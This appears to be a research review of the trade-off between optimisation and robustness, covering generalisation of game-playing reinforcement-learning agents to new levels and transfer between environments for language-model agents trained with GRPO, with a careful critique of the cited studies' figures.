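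| Design | Protection (common, rare) | Expected loss as planned | Expected loss after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 0.91, 0.09 | 1.20 | 10.85 |
| Allows for a possible swap | 0.74, 0.26 | 1.37 | 3.85 |
| Even split | 0.50, 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The optimised design is 40% better than the even split in the conditions it was built for, but more than five times worse after the swap. It tolerates moderate errors, staying ahead of the even split until the rare hazard's probability passes 9%, a ninefold increase. The compromise design is 0.17 worse than the optimised one in normal conditions and 7.00 better after a swap, so most of the fragility comes from the last bit of optimisation.

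In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) found that caution reduced average yield only slightly in the forest model too. Instead of maximizing average yield, they used an objective that weights large losses more heavily. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 with moderate risk aversion and to 0.888 with strong, and very large fires became much rarer. They conjectured that these forests would also cope better with a changed pattern of sparks, because their largest patches are smaller. They warned that caution could reduce average performance more in other models.

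An agent's expected return in training has the same form as expected loss here, so rare situations have little influence on its policy. The rest of the argument applies to agents only if doing better in common situations uses up something they need in rare ones.

### Selection in the short and the long run

Optimisation can also neglect rare events within the training distribution. In *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002) let 1,000 small grid forests evolve by mutation and selection. They scored one type, the "hares", on a single random spark per generation, and the other, the "tortoises", on their average result over every possible spark. Any forest whose yield fell below 0.4 died. The researchers reserved 50 places for each type.

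The hares lost their firebreaks in the corner where sparks seldom fell, grew denser and took nearly all the unreserved places. When a spark landed there, they died back to their 50 reserved places, while the tortoises survived and spread. The hares later took over again, and the cycle repeated. The probabilities of the sparks never changed, so the crashes came only from judging designs on too few events. Reinforcement learning also estimates returns from sampled runs, so an agent trained on a few runs at a time resembles a hare, and larger samples make it more like a tortoise. But even a tortoise fits its firebreaks to one pattern of sparks and would be vulnerable if that pattern changed.

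March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, made a related argument about firms. Exploitation refines what a firm already does, while exploration tries things whose value isn't yet known. The returns from exploitation come sooner and are more certain, so a firm that learns from its results tends to drift towards it. In his simulation, members of an organisation gradually adopted its shared code of beliefs, and the organisation revised the code to match the members who knew more. When members adopted the code slowly, the organisation ended up with more accurate beliefs, because differences of opinion lasted long enough for it to learn from them.

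This is much like the feedback loop that lowers a policy's entropy. Firms, though, must explore and make money at the same time with the same staff. Developers can let an agent explore in a simulator, where a failure uses up only computing time, and then release the finished policy, so they largely avoid March's dilemma in the training environment. The agent faces it again in a new environment if it has to explore there while every step affects its results.

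Cooper and Lenski (2000) studied twelve populations of *E. coli* that had lived on glucose for 20,000 generations, and found that they had become worse at using other nutrients. They thought the mutations that helped the bacteria on glucose had caused most of this decline. Leiby and Marx (2014) measured growth rates directly, found much smaller losses, and attributed them mainly to random mutations accumulating in functions the bacteria no longer used. If improving at one task directly damages an agent's other skills, the agent can keep those skills only by improving less, but if the skills decline through disuse, occasional practice might preserve them with almost no drawback.

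Specialising in one environment doesn't always measurably reduce performance in another. Bennett and Lenski (2007) grew 24 lines of *E. coli* at 20°C for 2,000 generations. On average, the lines became worse at growing at 40°C, but some adapted to 20°C with no detectable loss at 40°C.

How an environment changes also affects how well a system adapts. Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs*, evolved simulated logic circuits while switching every 20 generations between two goals that combined the same sub-problems differently. The circuits developed separate modules for the sub-problems and could adjust to each switch within a few generations by changing a few connections. Circuits that evolved towards one fixed goal usually had no such modules, and neither did circuits whose changing goals shared no sub-problems. Training an agent on varied environments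 may likewise help it adapt only if those environments share sub-problems.

### When a system can have both

Improving efficiency has to reduce resilience only when a system is on the efficient frontier, where it can't improve in one respect without getting worse in another. *Efficiency trades off against resiliency*, a post on the software blog Made of Bugs, makes this point about engineering. A server running at 100% of its capacity can't absorb a burst of traffic, and a program that relies heavily on specific assumptions is hard to change later. The post gives the example of Sorbet, a code-checking tool that the post's author helped build. An early decision to analyse code in a single pass made Sorbet fast but made some features of competing tools prohibitively hard to add. Many systems are far from the frontier, though, and fixing a careless mistake in one of them can improve both speed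 and resilience.

A policy early in training is also far from any trade-off frontier, which may be why Suau and colleagues' PPO agent got better in the icy maze before it got worse. If easy gains come first and trade-offs later, we would expect the decline to start late, although other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

Some systems have a mathematical limit on how well they can combine robustness and performance. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives analytical and numerical evidence of such a limit for networks with linear dynamics, in which each part responds in proportion to its inputs. Such a network can't be both as robust as possible to changes in its connections and as good as possible at responding to signals and carrying them over long distances. The result doesn't apply directly to neural networks, because their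 responses aren't proportional to their inputs.

The biological concept of degeneracy, in which different components have partly overlapping functions, suggests a way to improve the trade-off between efficiency and resilience. Suppose a transport company has six vehicles and three types of job. If two vehicles specialise in each type, the company can do two jobs of each type. But if demand changes to four jobs of one type and one of each of the others, it can do only four of the six. If each vehicle can instead do two types of job, with two vehicles for each pair of types, the same six vehicles can meet both patterns of demand in full.

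In *Evolutionary Mechanics*, Whitacre, Rohlfshagen and colleagues (2011) tested the principle on simulated vehicle fleets that planners had to prepare for uncertain future missions. Degenerate fleets were much more robust to unpredicted changes without being less efficient. When the researchers let the fleets' designs evolve after the environment changed, degenerate fleets also adapted faster and reached better final designs. In earlier work on evolutionary algorithms, by contrast, adding redundant copies of genes had little effect on adaptability and sometimes reduced it.

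Both examples assume that versatile components have no serious drawbacks. If a dual-purpose truck were slower at each job than a specialised one, the fleet would again have to trade efficiency for resilience. Whitacre and colleagues also found that degeneracy made it harder to plan centrally for the whole fleet, and *Degeneracy*, a 2010 paper on the biology, points out that new components can bring new vulnerabilities. Holling's warm-blooded animals show a similar trade-off. They control their temperature with five overlapping mechanisms, none of them notably efficient by itself, which together need about ten times the metabolic energy that a cold-blooded animal uses.

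Neural networks seem well suited to benefit from overlap because the same weights can serve many tasks. This is probably part of why training on one task sometimes improves performance on others. But overlap doesn't appear automatically, and rewarding a single narrow task doesn't specifically encourage it.

### Fixed budgets and second chances

The strongest of these arguments for a trade-off, highly optimised tolerance, assumes a fixed total of some resource and a design that does not change after release. A learned agent has several limited resources. Time is the hardest limit to avoid, because the agent cannot use the same step to check a corridor and to walk down it. Network size is fixed in any one model, but developers can build a larger one, and the limit matters only if the network has no spare capacity.

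An agent's chances of taking each action in a given state must add up to 1, so probability is also a budget. If only one of two routes is open, an agent without memory that tries it with probability r each time needs 1/r attempts on average. This is the same problem as the two hazards, with the table's figures as average numbers of attempts, which is why the square-root rule also appeared in the clothing example.

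Memory removes this budget, as it did when a route closed. An agent that tries the usual route first and the other one second needs 1.01 attempts on average in normal conditions and 1.99 after the swap, which beats every design in the table in both columns. For these two hazards, memory separates specialised structure from the mixture of robustness and fragility, which Carlson and Doyle (2002) argue in *Complexity and robustness* are "inevitably intertwined". The agent is still fragile in other ways, such as having no plan if both routes close.

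An agent with fixed weights and no useful memory fully meets the second assumption. Other agents can learn after release, through in-context adaptation or further training. If the optimised design in the table could detect the swap after one hazard and rearrange its protection, it would lose an average of 10.85 on that hazard and 1.20 on each one afterwards. Its total loss since the swap would fall below the even split's after twelve more hazards, without counting the losses it had avoided before the swap.

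That calculation holds only if the agent survives its first loss, which the hares did not. The agent must also notice that something has changed, and the reward in Balloch's lava experiments did not show the change. Where failures are obvious and do little harm, as in a text game that the agent can restart, an efficient agent that learns quickly may do better than a cautious one that doesn't. But a driving agent that takes its first icy bend at full speed may crash and never get to use what it learned.

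## What happened when simulated agents were tested outside their training levels?

Video games are convenient for testing these theories because a program can generate as many levels as researchers want. Researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others from the same generator. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built a game called CoinRun for this purpose. The agent's character starts at the left of each level, and the only reward is a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and an attempt lasts at most 1,000 steps.

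### How many levels an agent needs

The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one on an unlimited supply, for 256 million steps each. The agent with unlimited levels played about two million, so an agent with 100 levels would have played each one roughly 20,000 times. The agents were then tested on new levels with no further learning. The table gives the average success of the better of two networks over five runs.

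| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

The agents trained on 100 levels had the best training score and the worst score on new levels, 67%. Even that score may overstate their ability. In a later version of CoinRun, a policy trained with a blanked-out screen still earned half the maximum reward, so a 50% success rate may require very little skill.

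After training on 100 levels, a smaller network did as well as a larger one on new levels (66.8%), but it fell ten points behind when both trained on 16,000. The larger network's extra capacity helped only when the training levels were varied enough.

Agents needed many more training levels to generalize in harder games. In a maze game, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those mazes but only 87% of new ones, and the gap closed at around 128,000 training mazes. In CoinRun-Platforms, where the agent must explore a large level to collect several coins, agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 points on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. Agents trained on about 410,000 levels averaged 15.2 on both. In this game, then, narrow training made agents less robust without producing the best training score, although agents trained on intermediate numbers of levels had lower training scores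 than those trained on 100. Cobbe and colleagues think a large set of levels works as a curriculum, since skills learned on easy levels help with hard ones.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the work to the 16 games of Procgen. They found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap, and that larger networks learned faster and did better on new levels. They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, starting again from the first level after each failure. These agents became competent at the first several levels of most games, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing that applied to other levels.

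These experiments are old for the field, but researchers still test agents on unseen Procgen levels, as in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026).

### Does longer training lower the score?

The table compares agents that trained for the same length of time. It shows that training on fewer levels leads to worse performance on new ones, but not whether an agent trained on few levels would have done better if training had stopped earlier. To find that out, researchers have to test the same agent repeatedly as it trains, as Ghosh and colleagues did with the 50-level maze agents whose scores on new levels fell.

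Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, ran a similar test on four Atari games with alternative modes, which change features such as the speed of objects or what the player can see. They trained DQN agents in each game's default mode for 50 million frames and tested them in the other modes every 500,000 frames.

In Freeway, a chicken must cross a road without being hit by cars. One alternative mode adds buses and more traffic and speeds everything up. In two versions of this mode, the scores of agents trained in the default mode rose early in training and then fell, finishing at 0.2 and 0.1 crossings, almost the lowest possible score. In a third version, where some cars change speed, their score levelled off at 15.8 without any clear decline, well below the 29.9 reached by agents trained directly in that version.

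Farebrother and colleagues did not see as prominent a rise and fall in the other three games, Hero, Breakout and Space Invaders. They suggest that the alternative modes of those games were much more complex, which could mean that the agents never became good enough at them for their scores to fall much. In Freeway, adding two standard techniques that discourage a network from memorising its training data raised the final scores to 5.8, 4.4 and 20.6, and scores in the new modes kept rising for most of training. Training for 50 million frames in one mode therefore does not necessarily cause the decline.

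Another sign of an absolute decline is a trained agent that does worse than one acting at random. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, trained agents on a single hand-designed level of a game based on Zelda, in which the player finds a key and leaves through a door while avoiding enemies. The agents averaged 6.97 out of a possible 8 on that level. On three of the four other hand-designed levels they scored below a random player, for example −0.58 against 0.18. An untrained network usually acts almost at random, so training had probably made the agents slightly worse on those three levels. But the differences were under one point, and agents trained on a different level did worse than random on only two of the other four.

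Justesen and colleagues also trained agents on a stream of machine-generated levels, and more training did little harm to these agents' scores on hand-designed levels. Between 60 and 100 million steps, agents trained at a fixed difficulty improved their average score on the hardest generated levels from 3.56 to 4.38, while their average across the five hand-designed levels fell from 1.50 to 1.39. Agents whose levels got harder as they improved scored higher on both, rising from 4.28 to 4.51 on the generated levels and from 2.26 to 2.41 on the hand-designed ones. The gap between generated and hand-designed levels widened in both cases.

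Varied training levels help an agent only to the extent that they cover the levels it faces later. In Frogs, a road-crossing game, agents trained on progressively harder levels won 57% of the hardest generated levels but none of the hand-designed ones.

Longer training on one or a few levels can lower scores elsewhere, but it doesn't always. The clearest drops come from the 50-level mazes and from two modes of one Atari game. Much more often, the gap between training and test scores widens without such a drop.

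### Practising exploration instead

Later work found that performance on new levels depends on what an agent practises as well as on how many levels it sees. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, trained some agents on 200 levels for the game's usual reward and others purely to explore. The exploring agents earned

$$r_t=\log\left\lVert s_t-s_t^{k\text{-NN}}\right\rVert$$

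at each step, where s_t is a shrunken image of the current screen and s_t^{k-NN} is the k-th most similar screen from earlier in the same episode. The reward is high when the agent sees something unlike what it has already seen.

| Game | Gap when training for the usual reward | Gap when training to explore |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 38.8% | 1.7% |
| Jumper | 27.5% | 8.5% |
| Miner | 13.1% | 4.3% |

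Zisselman and colleagues suggest that exploration is harder to memorise because it produces more varied behaviour. But the two columns measure success at different tasks, so a small gap in the right-hand column doesn't mean the agent plays the game well. The exploring agents learned to avoid the goal of the maze, because reaching it would end the episode and stop further reward.

The researchers therefore combined the two kinds of training, using several policies trained for the usual reward and one trained to explore. At test time, the combined agent follows the reward-trained policies when they agree on an action and explores when they don't. After training on 200 mazes, it solved 83% of new ones, compared with 66% for the best earlier method. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024), Jiang and colleagues similarly found that agents did better in new contexts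 if they kept exploring throughout training.

Memory lets an agent adapt only if training has taught it a useful way to use what it remembers. In another experiment, Zisselman and colleagues hid the walls and the goal of each maze, so an agent could find walls only by bumping into them. An agent with memory solved 85% of its 128 training mazes but did about as well as a random policy on new ones. The researchers' explanation is that such an agent can use its early movements to identify which training maze it is in and then follow a remembered solution.

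### Running past the coin

An agent can fail in a new level because it can no longer play well, or because it plays well but heads for the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues call the first a capability generalisation failure and the second goal misgeneralisation. Their CoinRun agents, which learned to run to the right, are an example of goal misgeneralisation.

When the researchers moved the coin to a random reachable spot, the agents generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. They had trained on 100,000 levels, far more than the 16,000 that had nearly closed the gap in the original CoinRun, so a shortage of levels was not the problem. The agents had practiced jumping over many different obstacles but had never had to find a coin in an unusual place.

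Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made agents much less likely to miss the coin and run to the end, and larger shares reduced the problem further. If the training set was the usual 100,000 levels, random placement in only 2,000 of them greatly reduced a problem that training on tens of thousands of levels without it had not prevented.

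Even the agents that never trained with a moved coin missed it somewhat less often than a policy would if the coin were invisible. The coin may therefore have influenced their behaviour slightly, but not enough for them to collect it reliably.

In a game called Keys and Chests, each chest takes one key to open, and only opening chests earns a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so gathering every key was a good strategy. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, though half were useless. It sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys displayed in a corner of the screen.

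There isn't always a correct way to carry a goal over to a new environment. In one maze experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, but nothing in its training had established whether colour or shape mattered.

A low score doesn't distinguish the two kinds of failure, so Langosco and colleagues proposed a test based on the agent's path, τ. They compare how probable the path is under two mixtures:

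$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The left-hand mixture averages over policies that pursue some reward R, and the right-hand one over simple rules d that react to what is in front of the agent. Each η gives the prior probability of a reward or rule. If the score is low and the path is more probable under the left-hand mixture, the agent has misgeneralised its goal.

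A test of the method used scripted paths in a 20 by 20 grid. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that the behaviour was goal-directed for paths that led efficiently to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for a policy that moved at random until it crossed a memorised route. The method quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and choosing a sensible prior over goals is difficult.

Even in CoinRun, describing the agent as having one wrong goal is an oversimplification, because its actions and its predictions of reward had come to depend on different features of the same levels. The critic, the part of the network that predicts future reward during training, made its highest predictions next to the wall at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent kept running right and went through it in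 all 114 trials.

How much adaptability an agent has lost depends on how it fails. The CoinRun agent can still cross unfamiliar terrain, so it may need to learn only what to aim for, while an agent that falls into the first pit has more to relearn. Langosco and colleagues point out that intact skills can also make a failure worse, because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can reach harmful states that an incompetent one would not. Their experiments varied where the coin was, not how strongly training rewarded speed, so they don't show that becoming faster caused either problem.

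### When a simpler training environment works better

*The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct challenge to the idea that narrow training makes agents less robust. The title refers to a tennis player who learns indoors, without wind, and then plays better outdoors than someone who learned in the wind. The paper compares agents trained in a noise-free game with agents trained in a noisy one, testing both in the noisy game.

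They built small grid versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, and made 60 variants by changing the layouts, the noise and the behaviour of opponents. To add noise, they listed every state the game could reach and changed the probability of moving from state i to state j after each action:

$$T_\delta(s_i,a,s_j)=\frac{|S|\,p_{ij}+\delta_{ij}}{|S|+\sum_j\delta_{ij}}$$

Here p_ij is the original probability, |S| is the number of states and δ_ij is a random number from a normal distribution centred on zero. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In a game with 1,000 states, a δ of 0.1 gives a previously impossible move a probability of only about 0.0001, but there may be hundreds of such moves. In Pac-Man, these moves allow a ghost to jump across the board.

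Most of the agents used Q-learning or SARSA, two simple methods that keep a table of the estimated value of each action in each state. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results of 500 agents. In many of the Pac-Man variants, agents trained without noise scored higher in the noisy game than agents trained in it, whether the noise was low or high. In Pong and Breakout, the agents trained without noise did as well as the others or better.

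The effect also appeared with more natural changes. When tested against teleporting Pac-Man ghosts, agents trained against ordinary ghosts beat agents trained against teleporting ones. MIT News' *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions* reports the same result in another test, where ghosts moved normally except that they went up and down more often than left and right.

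The effect sometimes reversed, and differences in what the agents explored help explain when. Bono and colleagues recorded which state-action pairs each agent tried in training, then added the share tried only by the noise-free agent to the share tried only by the noisy one. This total was significantly lower in the games where noise-free training worked better. When both agents had tried much the same things, the one trained without noise had probably found it easier to learn what worked. Training in the noisy game was usually better when it led the agent into situations the other had never met. In the MIT News article, Bono compares this to a player who learns only a forehand indoors and then needs a backhand outside.

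The group averages are better evidence for this than the reported correlations, which are positive (0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong). By the paper's definitions, positive correlations would mean that noise-free training did better when exploration differed more. That contradicts the group averages, so one of the definitions or signs is probably wrong.

The Indoor-Training Effect must come from how agents learn. With enough experience and a perfect learning method, an agent trained in the noisy game would find the best policy for it and do at least as well there as any other agent. Real agents have limited experience, and noise makes it harder to tell whether an action was bad or unlucky. The advantage of noise-free training might therefore shrink or disappear with much longer training or a better algorithm. Table-based agents are also a special case, because they don't directly apply what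 they learn about one state to similar ones. Bono and colleagues found consistent results with DQN in Pac-Man, but they list deep reinforcement learning as a question for further work.

Even so, the results show that narrow training does not always reduce robustness. The noise-free agents' scores in the noisy game rose as they trained in their own, narrower one. The games also deducted a point for every time step, so the agents improved in the noisy game while their training rewarded speed.

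In CoinRun, by contrast, Cobbe and colleagues found that randomness in training improved performance on new levels. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones, or rewarding it for less predictable behaviour, helped more than any other technique they tried. This randomness pushed agents into parts of the levels they would otherwise have missed, whereas much of the noise in Pac-Man made outcomes less predictable without showing the agent anything it needed. An engineer choosing between a simple simulator and a noisy one would therefore want to know whether the noise leads the agent to situations it will have to handle later.

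## Does training a language-model agent in one environment harm it in others?

The game-playing agents above began as untrained networks, so they had almost no skill in other environments to lose. A language model already has broad abilities from pretraining. Before any fine-tuning, it can often buy a suitable product in a simulated shop or finish a few household tasks. Training in one environment could improve those abilities, weaken them or leave them unchanged.

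Two studies from early 2026 trained a language-model agent in one environment at a time, then tested it in the others with no further training. Xi and colleagues mostly found small gains in the other environments, while Liu and colleagues mostly found losses. Both used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that has the agent attempt each task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above their average.

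### Small gains and one steep fall

Xi and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Their five environments were WebShop (shopping), TextCraft (crafting), ALFWorld (housework), BabyAI (a grid world) and SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine). The table gives the 7B model's scores out of 100.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
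|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, the 7B model gained 41 points in the environment it trained in and 3.4 in the others. The 3B model gained 51 and 3.3. Across both models, 28 of the 40 scores in unseen environments rose and 12 fell, only three by more than 5 points. The test sets had 90 to 400 tasks, so changes of a point or two could easily be due to chance. The generalisation gap therefore widened greatly, but few scores clearly fell.

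Transfer was strongest where two environments needed the same skill. Training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score by 18.5 points. In Xi and colleagues' example, the untrained agent pasted the whole shopping request into the search bar and got lost in the results, while the agent trained on SearchQA searched for the key details and picked the right item. An agent trained in ALFWorld never had to refine a search, and in SearchQA it kept repeating nearly identical queries. Training in other environments helped least in ALFWorld and SearchQA. Xi and colleagues attribute this to strict rules for phrasing actions and to uninformative feedback. For example, ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" after every invalid action.

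The largest drop was in WebShop, after the 7B model trained in BabyAI. BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that lists the valid actions at every step. Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on this list, so it reasoned less well over long tasks and failed to produce valid actions where there was no list.

This explanation looks incomplete. After the same training, the 3B model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4, but its ALFWorld score fell from 13.2 to 4.5. The 7B model's ALFWorld score rose slightly. Neither WebShop nor ALFWorld provides a list, so dependence on a list should have hurt both models in both environments. Some difference in what the models could already do must matter too.

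Training in BabyAI also more than halved the length of one agent's runs. Before training, the agent misjudged where objects were and wandered about. Afterward, it walked straight to them. This doesn't show that greater efficiency caused the collapse in WebShop, because the two results come from different agents. The runs got shorter for a 3B model trained only on the easy BabyAI tasks, while the collapse occurred in a 7B model trained on all of them. The 3B model trained on all the BabyAI tasks got better at WebShop.

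Xi and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5-mini, to sort the failed runs into eight kinds of error. "Confirmation bias", in which an agent decides it has the answer and stops checking, made up more than 10% of failures in every setting. In WebShop, losing track of what it had already done accounted for 4.3% of failures among agents trained there and 21.9% among agents trained elsewhere. In SearchQA, guessing instead of searching accounted for 23.8% of failures among agents trained there and 21.2% among the rest, so it remained a common error even after training in that environment. Xi and colleagues conclude that trained agents tend to be overconfident. That may be right, but their analysis only compares trained agents in familiar and unfamiliar environments. Testing whether training made them stop checking would require sorting the untrained model's failures in the same way.

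### One environment after another

Xi and colleagues then trained the 7B model in one environment followed by a second, for all 20 ordered pairs. The model mostly kept the first skill. Its score in the first environment fell by an average of 2 points during the second round of training, and the largest drop was 9.3 points, in TextCraft after training in SearchQA. An agent that had scored 86.5 in WebShop still scored between 85.1 and 86.4 there after training in any of the other four environments.

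They also write that these agents matched or exceeded agents trained in the second environment alone, but in 15 of their 20 pairs the agent with earlier training in another environment finished lower. The average difference over all 20 pairs was 2.3 points. Most of the differences are negligible, but an agent trained in ALFWorld and then BabyAI scored only 75.6 in BabyAI, against 88.8 for an agent trained in BabyAI alone. These are all final scores, so they don't measure how quickly the agents learned.

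Training in BabyAI had reduced the agent's WebShop score to 10.3, but further training in WebShop raised it to 83.6, largely repairing the damage. Training in other environments raised its WebShop score less, to 13.6 after ALFWorld, 18.0 after TextCraft and 33.7 after SearchQA, which, like WebShop, is built around searching.

BabyAI training did the most harm to skills that an agent had gained incidentally from training in another environment. Training in TextCraft had raised the WebShop score to 38.3, and a round of BabyAI training then lowered it to 23.0. An agent trained in WebShop itself lost almost none of its WebShop score after the same round of BabyAI training.

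The order of training affected the agent's performance in environments it never trained in. The agent scored 40.6 in TextCraft after training in BabyAI and then SearchQA, but 25.0 after the reverse order. Xi and colleagues attribute this to moving from an easy environment to a hard one. Training in all five environments in sequence worked about as well as mixing them, though the agents forgot more of what they had learned in ALFWorld and SearchQA during training.

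### A study that found mostly losses

Liu and colleagues tested a Llama model with 8 billion parameters in WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban and SciWorld. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck, and SciWorld is a text-based science laboratory. The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so training elsewhere could hardly lower its scores there. Liu and colleagues therefore prepared two starting models. They trained the first with 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop. They trained the second to imitate expert runs from SciWorld, mixed with ALFWorld and WebShop runs produced by an earlier version of the model.

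Liu and colleagues trained each starting model for 150 steps in one environment and averaged the results over the last four saved versions and three repetitions. They left SciWorld out of the comparison for the first starting model, which hardly ever succeeded there. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Starting model | Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
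| Brief WebShop training | Start | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| | ALFWorld | 73.0 | 15.2 | 14.0 | – |
| | WebShop | 10.8 | 58.0 | 12.8 | – |
| | Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | 48.5 | – |
| Warm-up by imitation | Start | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| | ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| | WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| | Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| | SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

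Of the 18 scores in unseen environments, 16 fell. The average loss was about 10 points from the first starting point and 4 from the second. The smaller losses may be due to chance. All eight starting scores match a whole number of successes out of 128, which suggests that each comes from 128 test runs. A 20% success rate measured on that many runs has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If one starting score was too high, every later score compared with it would appear to have fallen. The drops in WebShop from 34.4 to about 15 are far too large to be explained this way.

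Some training environments did less harm than others. Liu and colleagues ranked the agents in each unseen environment and added up the ranks, so a lower total is better. With the warmed-up model, the agent trained on SciWorld came first with 3, followed by those trained on Sokoban (5), WebShop (6) and ALFWorld (8). Two properties of the training environments fitted this order better than realism did. One is how much information the agent has to read at each step, measured in characters. The other is how much planning a task requires, measured by the average length of a run, with failures counted as the maximum of 50 steps. Realism didn't explain the order, since Sokoban, an abstract box-pushing puzzle, ranked ahead of ALFWorld, a simulated household.

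| Training environment | Characters per observation | Average run length | Rank total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

With four environments and two properties, it is easy to find an explanation that fits, and Liu and colleagues call the evidence "indicative rather than conclusive". Across all four environments, runs are also longer where the warmed-up model's initial success rate was lower, from WebShop (highest success, shortest runs) to Sokoban (lowest success, longest runs). The second property may therefore just reflect how hard the environment was for that particular model.

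### Twice the gain for little extra loss

A simpler reading of these rankings is that the more an agent improves in its training environment, the worse it may do in others. Training in ALFWorld produced the largest gain in that environment and the worst results elsewhere, while training in SciWorld produced the smallest gain and the best results elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues tested this by doubling the Sokoban training to 300 steps. The agents' gain in Sokoban rose from about 36 points to about 68, more than any other agent had gained in its training environment. Yet the scores used to rank the training environments barely changed, and Sokoban still ranked first when they pooled both starting models and second, behind SciWorld, with the warmed-up model alone.

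| Starting model | Steps | Gain in Sokoban | ALFWorld | WebShop | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief WebShop training | 150 | 36.0 | 20.5 | 15.0 | – |
| | 300 | 67.9 | 19.2 | 15.8 | – |
| Warm-up by imitation | 150 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 34.0 | 13.0 |
| | 300 | 68.4 | 17.5 | 36.9 | 9.7 |

Three of the five scores in other environments fell, by at most 3.3 points, and two rose. Extending the SciWorld training from 150 to 240 steps raised the gain in SciWorld from 20.2 to 41.8 points and lowered the score in each of the other environments by 0.2 to 2.9 points. If narrow training did harm at a steady rate, the second half of the Sokoban training should have done about as much damage as the first. But the agent that started with brief WebShop training lost 19 points in WebShop during the first half and none during the second. These comparisons are the closest either study comes to testing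 whether getting better at one environment makes an agent worse in others, and they are evidence against a fixed ratio between the gain and the losses. However, Liu and colleagues measured success and did not measure whether the agents also solved the puzzles in fewer moves.

### Irrelevant text and written reasoning

If information-rich environments do less harm, adding information to an information-poor one should help. Liu and colleagues inserted irrelevant text into the agent's observations in half of the training runs. They added objects such as a rusty mug in ALFWorld, advertisements in WebShop, and things out of reach beyond the walls in Sokoban. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same.

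Of the 15 scores in unseen environments, 11 were higher with the extra text than without it, three were lower and one was the same. (These counts come from the paper's scores because its percentage improvements for the first starting model don't follow from those scores.) The agent that trained briefly in WebShop and then in Sokoban scored 24.8 in WebShop instead of 15.0. Performance in the training environments changed by no more than 4 points. The extra text reduced the losses but didn't eliminate them, since only one of the 15 scores ended above its starting level.

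Liu and colleagues regard this as causal evidence that the richness of information matters. But the inserted text was different each time, so it made the observations more varied as well as longer. Random clutter gives an agent less chance to rely on superficial features of the observation, and that alone could explain the benefit. Adding the same long passage to every observation would help separate the effect of length from that of variety.

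The agents in these experiments normally write out their reasoning before each action. Liu and colleagues repeated the training without this reasoning, and 13 of the 17 scores they report for unseen environments were lower. Some of the declines were severe. The warmed-up model trained in ALFWorld scored 30.5 in WebShop with reasoning and 1.0 without it. Liu and colleagues describe some of the declines as more than 200%, but a success rate can't fall by more than 100%.

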